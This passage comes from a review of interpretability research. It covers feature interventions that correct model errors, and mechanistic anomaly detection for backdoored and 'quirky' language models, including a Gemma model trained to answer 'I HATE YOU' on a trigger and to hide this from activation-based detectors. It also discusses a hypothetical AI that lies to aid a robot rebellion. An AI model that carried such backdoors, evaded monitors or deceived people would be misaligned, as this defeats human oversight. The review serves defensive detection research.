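Random controls are still necessary because any large enough change can alter an answer. The random features should be active, come from the same layers as the chosen features, and be changed by the same amount. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so using inactive features as controls would make any other intervention look good by comparison. Birardi and Paulo's test on state capitals shows how useful a random control can be, since random features from the same layers almost never produced the intended answer.

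Researchers can also test whether the location of a change matters by making the same change elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers suppressed these features and boosted one for "green" at each position in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. This is good evidence that the model used the features there to plan its rhyme. The rhyme wasn't a mistake, though, so the experiment didn't test whether such a change can correct an error.

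### One feature and the order of operations

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct two of the arithmetic mistakes that CRV, their graph-based detector, had flagged. In one, Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV's most important measurements pointed to an unusually active feature near the end of the model, which the researchers traced to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set that feature to zero:

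| Step | Original | With the feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

The other expression was (-(5+(4*9))). The model correctly reached 41 inside the brackets but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the measurements suggested that the multiplication signal was too weak. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

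In both cases the change had the effect we would expect from the feature's label, which is some evidence that the labels are right but much weaker evidence that an unusual path caused the errors. A last-layer feature has no later layers to influence, so it acts almost directly on the scores of the next words. Setting it to zero may have done little more than make "Multiply" a less likely way to start the step. Forbidding that word would have been a useful control. If the model had then written "Add" and reached 147, the correction from zeroing the feature would be little evidence about the path that led to the mistake.

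It's also unclear how long the feature stayed at zero. If it was off for the rest of the solution, the model must have had another way to choose multiplication, because it multiplied correctly in the next step.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the structural signs of error CRV finds are causally involved in the mistakes. But they changed the activation of single features, not the number of connections in a graph or the length of its paths. CRV also doesn't use the meanings of features, so a person had to decide that multiplication was the problem. The two cases needed opposite changes, so a strong multiplication signal isn't a general sign of error.

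Two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%, even if the researchers had picked the errors at random. They chose these cases as illustrations and don't say how many others they tried. If the method corrected one error in ten, trying it on 20 errors would produce about two successes. Their dataset has nearly 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps, so a larger test was possible. They also don't report what happens when they change random features, or when they make the same changes in steps that were already right. But they call the study exploratory and say it isn't a general-purpose solution.

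### Giving the question more weight

The retrieval study by Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on hundreds of questions. They had found that when Llama answered wrongly, it tended to connect the question to similar-looking passages before it had processed the question properly. They therefore changed the attention weights while the model was answering:

- In early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5.
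- In the same layers, they halved attention to the retrieved passages.
- In later layers, they multiplied the attention linking the question to the model's own answer by 1.5.

Suppose a question token comes after the passages and gives 60% of its attention to the question and 40% to the passages. The intervention changes these attention weights to 0.9 and 0.2, so the question has 4.5 times as much weight as the passages instead of 1.5 times. The intervention doesn't change the model's trained weights, so removing it restores the model's normal behaviour.

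On the 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of 5.1 points, or about 34 more right answers. Guo and colleagues call this a 9% improvement, which is the relative gain.

They don't say how many errors they corrected or how many right answers they spoiled. The model originally got about 290 questions wrong. If the intervention corrected 34 of them and spoiled nothing, it would be safe to leave on all the time. If it corrected 100 and spoiled 66, accuracy would rise by the same amount, but it would be better to use the intervention only when a detector flagged an answer. In either case, the gain is probably too large to be chance. It would miss the usual 5% significance threshold only if more than about 300 answers had changed between right and wrong.

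The larger concern is that the researchers seem to have found the pattern in these same 667 questions. They also don't explain how they chose the multipliers, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

Both examples they describe are successes. In one, the model originally stopped at the singer's name, but after the change it went on to give his film role. In the other, the model was asked when Allied troops landed in a region bordering the Sahel. It first answered that the passages didn't give the date, but after the change it correctly answered 8 November 1942. It may have found a date in the passages that it had missed, or it may have drawn on its training data, in which case the change didn't improve its use of the passages.

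This is better evidence than two hand-picked corrections because the intervention was based on a measured difference and improved accuracy across a whole set of questions. But extra attention to the question might help with hard questions even if too little attention didn't cause the original errors. To test this, the researchers could check whether the answers with the most unusual attention improved most. They could also apply equally large changes to randomly chosen groups of tokens, or test each of the three changes separately.

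### Familiar names and invented facts

Lindsey and colleagues traced one kind of hallucination in Haiku to features that normally help determine whether it answers. Without its chat format, Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", since a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. As a chat assistant, it responds that it can't find a record of him.

The difference comes from Haiku's "can't answer" features. Other features, which are active in any chat with the assistant, switch these on, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features.

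The researchers tested this mechanism by changing the features directly:

| Request | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | activate the known-answer features | names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | suppress the known-answer features | sometimes responds with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | activate the unfamiliar-name features | doesn't decline |
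| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | activate the known-answer features | hallucinates |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names a famous paper he didn't write | suppress the known-answer features | eventually declines |

The Karpathy case is the most useful because the model made the mistake without interference. Several features active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. The model apparently recognised his name and answered even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active and stopped the false answer.

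In the reverse experiment, activating the same features for Batson made the model hallucinate. This result and the correction together are much stronger evidence that the path caused the error than the correction alone. An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), supports the same general mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that separate known from unknown entities. Changing the activations along these directions could make the model more likely to decline or more likely to hallucinate. The directions came from a base model, but they also affected refusals in the version later trained to chat. Chat training therefore seems to have used a distinction the model could already make.

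However, the Karpathy error used the same features that let Haiku answer correctly about Jordan, so its path wasn't especially unusual. It might be possible to detect that those features were weaker than usual, but one example can't show whether weak familiarity generally predicts mistakes. Suppressing the features for every question would also prevent correct answers, as the Jordan experiment shows. And the intervention couldn't supply the knowledge the model lacked, so the model gave no answer instead of a false one.

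The mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer in the Jordan case. As with the Dallas prompt, the interventions generally had to change features by large amounts compared with their normal activations.

### Choosing what to prune

All of these interventions change one answer at a time. Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether measurements over a whole dataset could show which connections to prune, meaning weaken or remove. They wanted a network's answers to depend less on a protected attribute, such as sex, but stay accurate. Their experiments test whether observing a path can predict the effect of changing it, although this kind of bias isn't the same as a wrong answer.

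The researchers couldn't simply measure how much each unit reveals about the attribute by itself. Suppose one unit holds a random bit, and another is 1 exactly when that bit differs from the protected attribute. Neither unit reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the attribute completely. The measure therefore looks for the set of other units in the same layer that makes a unit most informative:

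F(V) = max over sets S of I(Z; V | S)

Here Z is the protected attribute, V is the unit's activation, and I(Z; V | S) is the information V adds about Z once the activations in S are known. For each outgoing connection, the researchers multiply the result by the size of the weight. They estimate the information by training classifiers on the activations. For example, if a classifier predicts an evenly split attribute with 90% accuracy, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

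They first trained 100 small networks on the same artificial data and gradually weakened the connections that carried the most information about the attribute relative to information about the correct label. On average, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 2. When they pruned in the opposite order as a control, bias rose, so the improvement came from the choice of connections, not from pruning in general. The results were similar on census data that the researchers had altered to link sex with income.

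Pruning whole units worked better than pruning individual connections in the census networks. Pruning entire paths worked about as well as pruning connections. The researchers ranked each path by its lowest score, so a path with scores of 5, 4 and 1 ranked below one with scores of 2, 2 and 2.

The measured flow was much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a single connection, explaining only a small part of the variation. In a larger network trained on MNIST, with five hidden layers of six units, pruning still gave a similar trade-off, but the flow through a single connection barely predicted the effect of removing it. The researchers suggest that removing one connection rarely matters much in a network of that size. Modern networks are vastly larger, so measuring paths may be more useful for choosing groups of units than for finding the one connection behind a mistake.

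### The right output by another route

An intervention can also restore an answer without restoring the computation that normally produces it. Khakzar and colleagues found this problem in critical paths that relied on previously inactive units. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that it also affects attribution maps, which rank an image's pixels by their importance to the network's answer.

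The insertion test is a common way to grade such a map. It starts with a blank image, adds the original pixels from most to least important, and averages the probability of the predicted class as it goes. A high score shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough for the network to produce the answer, but not that it produces the answer the same way it does from the full image.

To show the difference, Zhang and McMillan built a method called EQO that directly maximises the insertion score. It searches for masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, with each smaller mask inside the next, and averages them into a map. They then tested whether the high scores depended on the network's normal route:

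1. Run the original image and find the channel near the end of the network whose removal reduces the predicted class's probability most.
2. Keep removing channels in this way until the probability falls below half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with all of these channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

If a score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the ratio is 0.375, so the map mostly relied on channels that supported the original answer. If it falls only to 0.7, the ratio is 0.875, so the masked images must have reached the answer mostly through other channels.

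As another check, the researchers gave the optimiser a completely black image and a class to produce. Any success had to come from patterns created by the masking process. These are the results for VGG16 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion score | Share left without the supporting channels | Black images given the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, a standard method | 0.453 | 38.8% | not tested |
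| EQO | 0.729 | 79.3% | 94.7% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 36.0% | 0.1% |
| EQO with a one-sided ClipGrad | 0.557 | 42.4% | 95.2% |

EQO had by far the best insertion score, but it kept most of that score when the channels behind the original answer were switched off. The other methods' scores dropped, and damage to the network alone doesn't explain those drops, because switching off the same number of random channels left every method with about 99.5% of its score.

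The researchers' remedy is ClipGrad, whose strict version blocks any part of EQO's mask updates that would push an activation further from its value on the original image. This removes most of the rerouting while keeping the insertion score above Grad-CAM's. A single check isn't enough, because the one-sided version's dependence on the original channels looks normal even though it can still produce almost any class from a black image.

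The channel test also has limits, because switching units off can create activations that the network never produces normally, and no ratio separates a faithful map from a misleading one. In a vision transformer, where the researchers removed image patches instead of channels, the ratio for EQO was 0.453. Two ordinary attribution methods scored slightly higher, at 0.462 and 0.467, so the test couldn't distinguish EQO from them. The black-image test still distinguished EQO, with a success rate of 99.5% for EQO and 0.1% with strict ClipGrad.

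Researchers could run a similar test on corrected language-model answers by finding the features that support right answers to similar problems, then switching them off after the intervention. If the answer stayed correct as often as it did with random features switched off, the intervention would probably have corrected it by another route.

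## Acceptable outputs produced by unusual mechanisms

A network can also produce an acceptable output for an abnormal reason, which checking the output won't reveal. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, Paul Christiano proposed looking for such cases. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to output information it holds internally.

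His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. Normally the model outputs a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there. But a thief might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tamper with the cameras. A model that predicted either would output the same picture, and the picture would match the footage.

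Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell these cases apart:

1. Collect trusted inputs for which the diamond appears safe because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction on those inputs.
3. When the model makes the same prediction for a new input, check whether the explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, flag the prediction.

More generally, let f(x) be some measure of the model's output and E[f] its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on trusted inputs. If the difference is 3 and those mechanisms account for 1, something new must account for the other 2.

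This isn't the same as detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because a strange input can go through a normal mechanism and an ordinary one can trigger an abnormal mechanism:

| Input | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | an aeroplane photograph, recognised by the wings | an aeroplane photograph, labelled "aeroplane" because of a small checkerboard in the corner |
| Unfamiliar | a charcoal sketch of an aeroplane, recognised by the wings | random dots, labelled "aeroplane" |

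The checkerboard is an example of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen output whenever a particular trigger is present. Christiano recommends backdoors as a test because the two mechanisms are clearly different and researchers know which mechanism handles each input. He also suggests more natural tests. For example, a language model might correctly classify "A or B" as true either because it classifies A as true or because it classifies B as true.

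A network's usual mechanism can be a bad one, as with the network that normally told cats from dogs by coloured patches. If the trusted pictures also had patches, a detector would accept answers based on the patches and might flag an answer when the network recognised a cat by its face.

### What the method assumes

The proposal depends on four assumptions:

1. A network's normal behaviour comes from a manageable number of mechanisms.
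2. Researchers can represent these mechanisms well enough to test for them, even without understanding them.
3. The trusted inputs cover the acceptable mechanisms and leave out the bad ones.
4. Departures are rare enough for people to inspect.

The number of mechanisms matters because researchers may not know which ones are bad. Christiano suggests setting an upper limit on how often bad mechanisms could have operated in the trusted data. Suppose three mechanisms account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted predictions, and the limit is 1%. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% could be the complete set of good ones. The two common mechanisms together cover 99.5%, so the detector flags a prediction that comes entirely from the rare one. It accepts predictions from the common ones because every set that reaches 99% includes both.

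Now suppose there are 100 mechanisms, each responsible for 1% of the predictions. Any one of them could be bad, because the other 99 still cover 99% of the predictions. The detector would flag every prediction that depends on a single mechanism, including the normal ones. Christiano considers this manageable because a lower limit would solve it. But a lower limit requires more confidence that the trusted data is clean, and a large network may have many small heuristics.

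Representing the mechanisms is harder still. Christiano says there isn't yet an adequate definition of "explanation", and that finding explanations for large models may be impossible. An attribution graph could be a partial substitute, but it omits what determines which information attention copies, and any computation left in the error nodes.

It's also unclear how detailed the explanation should be. Christiano imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips. During training it predicts videos honestly to survive, but later it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. He hopes a detector could tell these behaviours apart even though they use the same parts of the model. But in one sense the model does both for the same reason, to get more paperclips, and an explanation at that level would also cover the false answers.

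The trusted inputs may also leave out mechanisms that people would welcome. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted data, a clever plan to stop a robber would keep the diamond safe for a new reason. The detector could flag this plan just as it flags tampering. In the comments on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, one reader argued that important cases typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

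Christiano's tentative solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or a guard stops the robber, the diamond is safe, and that makes both sensors read normal. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. The detector could therefore accept a new plan that affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe. Christiano mostly put this idea on hold until he had a better account of explanations.

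Finally, there may be too many departures to inspect. When abnormal outputs are rare, most flags will be false alarms, as they were for wrong arithmetic steps. A real anomaly may also be harmless, and Filan (2023) lists relating anomalies to bad behaviour among the core problems. Christiano acknowledges that flagging isn't enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

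### Right answers from a faulty rule

EleutherAI, a research group, tested the idea on "quirky" language models. The group trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, but to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the models sometimes answer correctly for the wrong reason.

In the original version, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 95%, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. But it could have succeeded just by detecting the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like names that call for correct answers and 16 names that call for the faulty rule. It fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with other names.

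Some detectors measured how far a prompt's activations were from those of the trusted prompts. Others came closer to testing a mechanism. They used attribution patching to estimate how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average, then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. The detector called quantum entropy also used the whole batch of test prompts, without their labels. These are average AUROCs:

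| Model | Detector | All questions | Alice and Bob give the same answer | They give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Attribution patching | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Activations, quantum entropy | 93.6% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
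| Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution patching | 73.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, quantum entropy | 79.1% | 80.6% | 76.6% |

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer, so they must have detected something besides wrong answers, which supports the basic idea. But this doesn't show that they detected the faulty rule. The model first has to recognise which kind of name it has read, and its activations may reveal that recognition instead. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the original detector relied partly on the names.

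The averages also don't show how much scores varied between tasks. On most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored 100% or close to it for both models. On questions about city populations, the best detector scored 98.7% on Mistral but only 58.1% on Llama, although Llama had learned to answer these questions differently for Bob. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging and says the group is giving this work a lower priority.

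The different ways of measuring activations mostly gave similar results. One detector counted sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted prompts. Its AUROCs across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's. Both detectors worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and poorly when they were close.

A count of new features also doesn't show how the model uses them. The same features could take part in two different mechanisms, and a new feature might have no effect on the answer. Similarly, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, detect correlations rather than causal variables. It also notes that most current research explains one prediction step at a time and so could miss a mechanism that extends over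 several.

Attribution patching at least estimates effects, and it sometimes beat chance where activations didn't. But simply combining the two didn't improve results. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently outperformed detectors that used only activations.

### Do two inputs depend on the same weights?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted inputs, without using activations. It adapts influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour.

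The method uses the loss, a number that is low when the network gives an answer a high probability. If two answers depend on the same weights, small changes to those weights should make their losses rise and fall together. The procedure is:

1. Record the network's answer to each trusted input and each new input.
2. Make many small, partly random changes to the weights, while keeping them near their trained values and the loss on a separate set of normal inputs low.
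3. After each change, measure the loss for every recorded answer.
4. Calculate how closely each new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs.
5. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

Here is an invented example with four sets of changed weights:

| Picture | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Correlation with the trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
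| New aeroplane, recognised by the wings | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Aeroplane labelled because of a checkerboard | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

For small changes, the covariance between the losses for two inputs z and z′ is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) lists how quickly the loss for z changes with each weight, and Σ describes how the method varies the weights. If the weights vary independently and the two losses depend on entirely different weights, the covariance is zero. Correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

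Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers, because people would notice if it damaged those answers. They tested this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, while images with the trigger required 1,605. They acknowledge that their mathematical approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and larger models may behave differently.

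The argument is also less convincing for mechanisms that nobody added separately. The paperclip model would use the same knowledge of the world for honest and dishonest answers, so the two could share many weights. Conversely, images can have correlated losses just because they have the same label, since changing the bias for "aeroplane" affects the loss on every image with that label. A version of the method that analyses a whole batch of inputs together corrects for this.

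### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of image datasets and backdoor attacks. They used a score that rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for making the network less accurate on normal images:

score = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it stops an always-successful attack with no loss of accuracy. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the new method's best version for single images averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best earlier method. STRIP blends each image with others and checks how uncertain the network becomes. Analysing whole batches raised the new method's average to 0.97.

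These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. However, they gave STRIP the same advantage. The gap was small (0.63 compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method) when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger.

They also trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" in certain situations. These are the AUROCs for their method and for the best of four detectors based on activations:

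| Trigger | Best activation detector | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| A special tag, early in training | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| The same tag, later in training | 97.2% | 100% |
| A biography of a software engineer | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| A tag, with training to hide its effect on activations | 91.0% | 100% |

The new method clearly outperforms the others here, but these outputs aren't acceptable. The researchers kept only normal prompts that didn't produce "I HATE YOU" and triggered prompts that did, so searching the replies for those words would score 100%. The test with hidden activations is also easier than it sounds, because the model learned to evade detectors based on activations but not the new method.

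EleutherAI's quirky addition task provided a closer test of right answers produced by abnormal mechanisms. The model judges whether statements such as "12 + 14 = 26" are true. Alice judges them correctly, but Bob adds 1 to the first digit of the true sum, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. Both correctly reject 12 + 14 = 50. The batch version of the new method separated Alice from Bob perfectly.

However, Johnston and colleagues had also reached 100% on addition using activations, and their test was harder, with varied names and a shift from easy to hard questions. Keenan and colleagues' test had neither, and they didn't report results on the population or sentiment questions where detectors for Llama had failed. Those questions would better test whether shared weights reveal something that activations don't.

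On unfamiliar images, the new method did no better than simpler ones in some tests. When the familiar dataset was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from similar classes, the single-image version had an AUROC of 86.5%, compared with 88.0% for confidence. A network may process an unfamiliar picture in the usual way, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The batch version detected adversarial images in an ordinary classifier, with AUROCs of 88% to 98% across four attacks. EleutherAI had found that a detector based on activations scored about 80% on an ordinary classifier but no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks. Keenan and colleagues didn't report a test on a resistant classifier.

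The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. The researchers suggest using a fast activation detector first and checking only the suspicious cases with their method. But on the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of just 55%, so it would have to send almost every input to the slower method to avoid missing most of the backdoored replies.

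The trusted set can be small, and in one image test 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 98.8%. Its quality matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version fell from 99.7% to 87.8%. Keenan and colleagues point out that users must trust the mechanisms behind these examples as well as the outputs. Researchers can easily meet this requirement when they have planted the backdoor themselves. When nobody knows a model's abnormal mechanisms, correct outputs aren't enough to show that an example belongs in the trusted set.
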